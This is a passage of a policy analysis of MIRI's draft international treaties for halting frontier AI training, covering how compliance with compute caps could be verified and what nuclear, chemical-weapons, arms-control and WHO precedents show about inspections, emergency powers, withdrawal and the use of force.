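An earlier report would help more than a faster vote. Under both MIRI drafts, a site breaks the rules once it contains more than 16 undeclared H100-equivalents, whether or not training has begun. Electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers may see evidence of this months before training starts. The November agreement protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, so a good reporting programme should make sure they know they are protected.

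A treaty could also require a suspect site to power down as soon as the council calls for an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, includes temporary pauses of computer clusters among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence. It places them after milder steps, such as requests for clarification and focused investigations. With only 28 hours available, the pause would have to come first. The owner could then lose a day's work because of a false report, so the rule would need some protection against malicious complaints.

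### Finding the chips

To confirm a halt, a verifier has to know that the chips at the site have stopped the run and that no other chips have taken it over. Baker and colleagues similarly separate checks on the declared use of chips from the search for undeclared use, and warn that a violator will usually choose whichever is easiest to get past. Excellent sensors in known data centres would therefore achieve little if nobody was looking for secret data centres.

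The clusters that can train fastest are the hardest to hide. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect such a site's waste heat and power lines. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use comparable amounts of power.

The next table combines their training times with their plan for finding clusters after the agreement takes effect.

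| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities should find it by | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Harder below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Hard |

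Under the plan, clusters of each size except the largest would be found at about the time they could first reach the cap, or slightly before. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves little room for delay. The plan also assumes that governments begin tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement starts.

However, a government could follow the plan and still break the treaty. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the plan's estimate for the smallest ones is two years. The negotiators should either extend the deadline for small clusters or explain how governments could meet it.

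Chipmakers' and distributors' sales records are probably the best starting point. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects bought most of their chips through traceable channels. Authorities could compare the records with owners' declarations and visit sites where the two do not match. They could also pay owners to move small clusters into monitored buildings, or offer them cheaper electricity there.

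The records will not account for every chip. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, assembled in one place, could pass the cap in 2.8 hours. New chips are easier to track. Scher tentatively estimates that about three factories make the main processors for almost all AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from there.

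### Confirming what the chips are doing

A halt is easiest to confirm when every chip at the site is off. Inspectors can look at the machines, electricity meters can show that the building is drawing almost no power, and tamper-evident cameras can record the site after the inspectors leave. This could begin with present technology. However, shutting off every chip also stops every lawful service running in the building, so governments will want a way to stop training while other work continues.

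Power measurements can help confirm that training has stopped, because training and answering customers' questions produce different patterns of power use. Baker and colleagues consider this a useful but coarse check. A more ambitious method is to compare the total work the owner has declared with the total the sensors indicate. If the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or the work takes suspiciously long, the chips may also be doing undeclared work.

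This comparison always has a margin of error. Suppose the sensors can account for 95% of the computation in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The other 5% is the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 days. Sensors on every chip would reduce the uncertainty, but NVIDIA alone was expected to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024, so monitoring them all would require millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

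Network measurements can also help show whether training has stopped. Scher explains that in a common training method, groups of chips process different data and repeatedly exchange the resulting changes to the model. Groups that are only answering customers' questions exchange much less, so limits on the connections between chips would hamper training much more than answering questions. Scher leaves open how large the groups should be.

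A network tap can provide more detail by recording a random sample of the data that passes between chips. The verifier can then check whether the sample fits the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap that records all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. Simpler taps would record less and would mainly support other methods.

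The verifier can also rerun randomly chosen segments of the declared work, using code, data and intermediate results provided by the owner, to see whether the results roughly match. If 10% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 44 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or 99%. If 1% are false, the chance falls to 36%. Both percentages are correct only if the verifier recognises every false segment it checks. Baker and colleagues do not take that for granted, and want further tests for fabricated records. Rerunning the declared work cannot show that the chips did nothing else, so it needs to be combined with the power measurements.

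No developer wants to hand its model to a rival government for these checks. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides help to secure. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, and the model's owner controls what information leaves the cluster, which may be only a yes or no. Human auditors could investigate more flexibly, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues cite a suggestion by Harack and others that volunteer auditors might work in physical isolation.

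In principle, the most precise evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of each job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without revealing the data to each other. The British AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined.

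Current versions of these security technologies probably could not withstand attacks by a determined government. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so treaty members might have to tolerate flawed chips for years.

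### People as a source of evidence

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could provide evidence without new hardware. Large AI projects involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people it would be 26%.

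The 1% figure is invented, and a government that planned to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Automation could also reduce the number of engineers who know about a run. Baker and colleagues still expect people to build and maintain the data centres, and they propose regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers. These would make it harder to silence a witness, especially if every employee attended and nobody could tell who had said something important.

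Interviews work differently because a witness may reveal a violation by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

### What is ready and what still needs work

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical difficulty they identified. But they concluded that governments could not yet rely on the technical methods, because many of the devices did not exist or had not been seriously tested.

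| Method | What it can help confirm | Work still needed | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, meters and cameras | Chips at a known site are off | Staff and rights of access | Now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | A secret site or a false declaration | Legal protection and safe ways to report | Now, with uncertain reliability |
| Power and other physical sensors | Total chip use roughly matches the declared work | Better models of normal power use, and many sensors | After further research |
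| Network taps | Traffic between chips matches the declared work | Suitable devices and methods of analysis | After further research |
| Rerunning declared work | The owner described the work accurately | Trusted clusters and tests for fabricated records | After further research |
| On-chip mechanisms | Exactly what each chip computed | Much stronger hardware security | Two to five years |

Scher and colleagues take the last estimate from Aarne and others. It is for mechanisms that must resist a capable state with much to lose if caught, and less secure versions might be ready within months. The estimate was more than a year old when Scher and colleagues adopted it, but they knew of no significant progress in that time.

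Until recently, few people were working on these problems. Baker and colleagues report that research on one family of devices that would monitor and restrict chips received grants of $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s. Donors announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes, then paying expert attackers to look for weaknesses, and only then manufacturing the devices in large numbers. A government that wants the option of a halt later would have to fund this work before deciding whether to sign a treaty.

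### Small clusters and models that already exist

The methods Baker and colleagues review apply to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months. At the speed used above, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, ten times MIRI's cap. Even if all the methods worked as planned, they might not detect a run that only just exceeded the cap. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would depend much more on sales records and local police.

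Baker and colleagues see an advantage in leaving small computers alone, since it limits government intrusion. This is reasonable if dangerous training continues to need thousands of chips. If it comes to need fewer, governments would have to choose between a less reliable halt and much wider surveillance.

Models that already exist are a harder problem. Turning off the chips does not delete saved copies of the unfinished model, and a finished model may be dangerous on far fewer chips than it took to train. Baker and colleagues think on-chip mechanisms and network taps might help by keeping a model encrypted and allowing it to run only on monitored chips. These protections would have to be in place before any copy left the monitored system.

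Scher and colleagues agree that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. Some companies already monitor for customers who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how complete this monitoring is. They warn that verification could become more expensive, or even impossible, if AI becomes more capable before a halt begins.

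The two groups differ on how long a halt could remain verifiable. Baker and colleagues think that cheaper chips and better algorithms will probably make it impossible to prevent violations indefinitely, so they would use the time before then to prepare defences. MIRI doubts that defences would be enough and relies instead on its research ban, so how long the cap remained verifiable would depend on how well governments could enforce that ban.

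## What the drafts borrow from nuclear, chemical and health institutions

Most of the inspection and emergency clauses in the AI drafts have precedents in older agreements and institutions, so there is a record of how such clauses work in practice. Miotti took principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. MIRI's two drafts also draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the American-Soviet arms treaties and the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues rightly caution that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism will work.

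### The IAEA's Board

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues want a similar agency for AI, as does PauseAI. According to the notes to both MIRI drafts, their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, which the notes mistakenly call the "NPT's Board of Governors". The NPT has no board, and its negotiators gave the inspection work to the IAEA, which already existed.

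That Board has 35 members. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board first chooses the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. It elected eleven of them in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

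Each member of the IAEA Board of Governors has one vote, and nobody has a veto. Two thirds of the members must be present. The budget needs two thirds of the votes cast, and most other decisions need a simple majority. With the minimum of 24 members present, 13 votes are always enough for a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, and there can be many of them. In June 2025, 11 members abstained when the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3.

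MIRI's September treaty keeps most of these voting rules but gives the guaranteed seats to the UN Security Council's five permanent members instead of the technical leaders. MIRI compares its ten elected seats to the IAEA's regional ones, but the regional seats it quotes go to technically advanced states without an election. An AI council that followed the IAEA's formula would probably give seats to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because they make chips and chipmaking equipment, and could replace them if the industry moved elsewhere. Under the September treaty, all three would have to win an election to get a seat, unlike France and Russia.

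The November agreement's council bears little resemblance to the IAEA's Board. It has two members, needs both to agree, and does not answer to a general conference. The comparison seems to be left over from the September commentary, where it made more sense.

Whatever seat formula drafters choose will probably also be hard to change. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of argument over the IAEA's Board, which began with 23 members. Negotiations that ended in 1999 produced an amendment on the Board's composition, but it has still not entered into force. Twelve member states belong to no regional group and so cannot hold a seat.

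### What the IAEA can do about a violation

The IAEA cannot order a government to shut down a reactor. If its Board of Governors finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it and must report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

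MIRI's pause orders and the Director-General's power to change the training limits for 30 days therefore go well beyond the IAEA model. The IAEA's own Director General works under the Board's control and has no comparable power over what states may do.

The IAEA's rule is stricter in that its Board must report any violation it finds to the Security Council, whereas MIRI's commentary says only that its council may take a case there. Making the report compulsory would remove one vote from the procedure, but under the November agreement the United States and China would still have to agree on the finding first.

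### North Korea, 1993

In 1992 North Korea (the DPRK) declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, and the inspectors' results did not match the declaration. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says the discrepancies suggested undeclared plutonium. Scher and colleagues add that intelligence from other governments contributed to the case. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

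In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General called for a special inspection in North Korea. Such inspections let the agency go beyond the places it routinely visits. The rules set no notice period. A British minister told Parliament in 1992 that they required prior consultation with the state, but that the agency's Board could demand action "without delay" if the matter was essential and urgent. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it told the Security Council it intended to leave the NPT.

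On 1 April the IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. Its resolution found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons. That was enough for a referral, without a claim that North Korea had built a bomb. This rule is useful for AI because a government that hides evidence cannot then benefit from the lack of proof. MIRI's draft applies the same reasoning when it requires owners to switch off chips that nobody can verify, though that is a much heavier consequence than a referral to the Security Council.

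On 11 May, forty days after the Board's decision, the UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution that called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China abstained. In forty days, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's training cap three times.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, but the dispute over the plutonium continued. In May 1994 the country hurriedly unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The Security Council's president called for immediate consultations, and on 10 June the Board concluded that North Korea was continuing "to widen its non-compliance". An AI developer could destroy evidence even faster by deleting training logs and saved copies of a model.

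North Korea finally froze the reactor under a bilateral deal with the United States, agreed in October 1994, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, which lasted about eight years. The deal is encouraging for anyone who hopes that the United States and China could agree on an AI halt, though North Korea was compensated for stopping and kept its equipment.

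The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 the IAEA's Board deplored this "in the strongest terms" and demanded that North Korea let them return, as PBS (2003) reported. A few days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote that the agency had attempted only two special inspections. The other was in Romania in 1992, after the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and concerned plutonium experiments that his government had not reported and the new one had no reason to hide. The request came in May and the Director General reported the results in September, with little publicity. Of the two attempts, only the one in which the government wanted the truth to come out succeeded.

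### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Both MIRI drafts take their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its most important rule. Under the convention, any member can demand an inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No government is known to have used this power since the convention took effect in 1997. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited international experts to take samples at home but did not demand an inspection in Russia. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, provoking a demand in return, or looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations,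 though nobody can tell how many.

| | Needed to send inspectors | Needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency's request and, in practice, the state's cooperation | The state's refusal, at the cost of a referral |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One state's demand | 31 of 41 council members |
| MIRI, September 2025 | 8 of 15 council members, if all vote | 8 of 15, if all vote |
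| MIRI, November 2025 | Both council members | Either council member |

Both MIRI drafts improve on the Chemical Weapons Convention's timing by requiring access within 24 hours of the council's call. Under the convention, a state can keep inspectors outside the suspected site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. A drafter could also keep the convention's voting method by letting an inspection proceed unless both the United States and China objected.

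### The American-Soviet commissions

The November agreement has much more in common with the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), under which each side verified the other's compliance without an international agency.

These treaties set up joint commissions to deal with practical problems and complaints. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, START I had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Each brought together two delegations that met in private, could act only by agreement, and could not order either country to do anything. The November council could deadlock in the same way, but it would have far more to do, since it would approve inspections,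 judge violations and govern an agency with authority over other countries.

The routine inspections worked well for years. MIRI notes that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors stayed outside former missile factories and weighed and scanned the vehicles that came out. START I also required the two sides to share almost all the flight data from missile tests, and any equipment needed to read it. Scher and colleagues see this as a model for giving inspectors data about chip use.

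New START allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other up to 18 times a year at short notice, and the host could not lawfully veto an inspection. The November agreement requires joint approval for each challenge inspection, so in this respect it is weaker than the treaties it resembles. However, New START inspections were to declared sites. For secret sites, both countries relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence. An AI treaty would need a stronger right of access than the two countries ever gave each other.

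The commissions did much less when one side had deliberately broken the rules. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it. American officials raised it in the treaty's joint commission, but the Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, when relations had improved, and then agreed to dismantle the radar. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. That treaty's commission discussed the accusation at two meetings without resolving it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

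A wider political dispute disrupted New START. Russia refused to resume inspections in August 2022, called off a commission meeting that November, and suspended its participation in February 2023 in protest at Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same risk. A crisis over Taiwan could stop inspections even if both governments still feared superintelligence.

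### Numbers can cause disputes too

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent arguments over the meaning of words. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

The history of that treaty only partly supports their argument. Nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. The estimates had wide margins of error, and in the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of probable violations that many seismologists doubted. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could lead to similar disputes if inspectors had to estimate a run's size from a building's electricity use.

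### When a deadlock restores the penalty

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual way to restore sanctions despite the Security Council veto. The Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any of the main participants could complain that Iran was seriously breaking the deal. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

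Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China said the move was invalid and that they would not recognise it, leaving states divided over whether the sanctions were legally in force.

Scher and colleagues mention the Iran deal but do not copy this procedure, although a pause order that stayed in force until both the United States and China voted to lift it would work in much the same way. Such a rule would be harder to get accepted, because the two countries would be bound by it themselves, whereas the permanent members designed the original for use against Iran.

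### Leaving the treaty

All three article-by-article drafts let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. MIRI credits this wording to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Article X of the NPT already had it in 1968. The NPT leaves that decision to the withdrawing state alone, but requires it to give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and a statement of the events.

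North Korea showed how little this clause can restrain a determined government. When it announced its exit in January 2003, it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already given the rest in 1993. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea also kept the reactor and the knowledge it had gained as a member.

MIRI's rule that a departing state must give up its chips would address this, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not readily find anything so demanding in earlier treaties. Their withdrawal clause requires the state to notify the treaty's own agency but not to explain why it is leaving. That requirement would be worth restoring, because it is easy to meet and gives other governments something specific to answer or negotiate about.

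A long notice period for withdrawal, such as the twelve months in MIRI's drafts, does not necessarily restrain a great power. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, since the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under it. That treaty required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and by 1937 it was building the largest battleships in the world.

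### Article 51 and preventive attacks

Under both MIRI drafts, Protective Actions can include military attacks on data centres. These actions are based on two parts of the UN Charter. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Chapter VII lets the Security Council impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the firmer legal basis, because it does not require an attack to have begun. The Security Council could decide that a secret superintelligence project threatened world peace and authorise states to destroy it. But any permanent member could veto that decision, and Chapter VII does not support MIRI's rule that one state may attack without a prior vote.

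MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter for that rule, and international lawyers disagree about when the article allows force. Some read it literally and allow force only once an attack has begun. Many others also allow it when an attack is about to happen. They often cite a formula the United States drew up in the 1840s, after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, under which the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation". Very few accept preventive force against a danger that is still developing. In 2004 an expert panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack, but advised states that feared a more distant threat to take their evidence to the Security Council. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits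 the article sets.

A training run would be difficult to fit into any of these views, because the developer is not planning to attack anyone and may sincerely believe that its model is safe. MIRI could answer that the law assumes a victim can still defend itself after the first attack, which would not be true of superintelligence. Some governments have made a similar argument about nuclear and terrorist threats. But this argument depends on knowing that a particular run is dangerous, and a breach of the FLOP cap would not show that, because MIRI deliberately set the cap below the danger level.

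Advance consent is probably a better argument between members. A state that signs the treaty agrees to let others act on its territory in defined circumstances. A comparable clause in the African Union's founding treaty permits intervention in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity if the Union's assembly approves, but the assembly has never used it. Consent also does not justify an attack on a country that has not joined, and a government could try to withdraw its consent after an attack had been launched.

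In the notes to Article XII, Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges. They also mention the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the attacks were lawful, and many lawyers thought the bombings were unlawful.

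The notes omit a counterexample. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, with even the United States voting in favor, but imposed no penalty.

The strikes of 2025 may also make governments less willing to declare their data centres. MIRI points out that Iran agreed in 2015 to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and that both were bombed in 2025. MIRI sees this as a reason to gather dangerous equipment in a few places, because it makes a violator easier to stop. A government asked to move all its AI chips into listed buildings might see the bombings as a reason to refuse.

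### The World Health Organization's emergency declaration

None of the drafts appears to cite the World Health Organization (WHO), although its Director-General has one of the few existing powers that resemble MIRI's 30-day emergency power. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General must first consult a committee of outside experts and consider the evidence from the affected country, but makes the final decision, and neither that country nor the WHO's member states can veto it.

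The Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency quickly by the standards of international organisations. The WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to consider the new coronavirus in China. It met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared an emergency that day. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox, a viral disease, although the evidence was disputed and most of the committee had not supported a declaration, and he kept his job.

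However, a declaration leads only to temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. In January 2020 the WHO advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but dozens of governments restricted travel. The WHO also could not send investigators into China without the government's permission.

Governments may have given the WHO's Director-General so much discretion because nobody has to obey the official's decisions. The Director-General in MIRI's draft would decide just as quickly, but the new training limits would be binding. The WHO's experience therefore supports the claim that a single official can raise an alarm in time, but it provides little evidence about whether a great power would stop a valuable project in response.

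An AI treaty could begin by allowing its Director-General, advised by an expert committee, to declare an emergency over a class of training runs and publicly recommend a pause. No government would have to obey, but a company that continued despite the published warning might worry its insurers and investors. The treaty could make such recommendations binding later, once governments had seen how the Director-General used the power.

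### Strong states and emergency powers

Governments have seldom used emergency powers against a strong state. The IAEA has attempted two special inspections, in Romania and North Korea. The Security Council has authorised major military operations against North Korea, Iraq and Libya, but never against one of its permanent members. Even Iraq accepted unusually intrusive weapons inspections only after losing a war in 1991.

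These powers may deter violations and so rarely need to be used. But in the cases of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Russian missile, a strong state broke a treaty, the other side found out, and the formal procedure could not make the violator stop. The problem is worse for AI because the most capable developers are in the United States and China.

Routine access has a better record than emergency access. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them without any known challenge inspection. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors and over 1,400 cameras. Governments usually accepted these visits before anyone accused them of wrongdoing, when agreeing did not look like an admission of guilt. The nearest equivalent in the AI drafts is to station inspectors permanently in declared data centres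 and require their approval before a large run can start.
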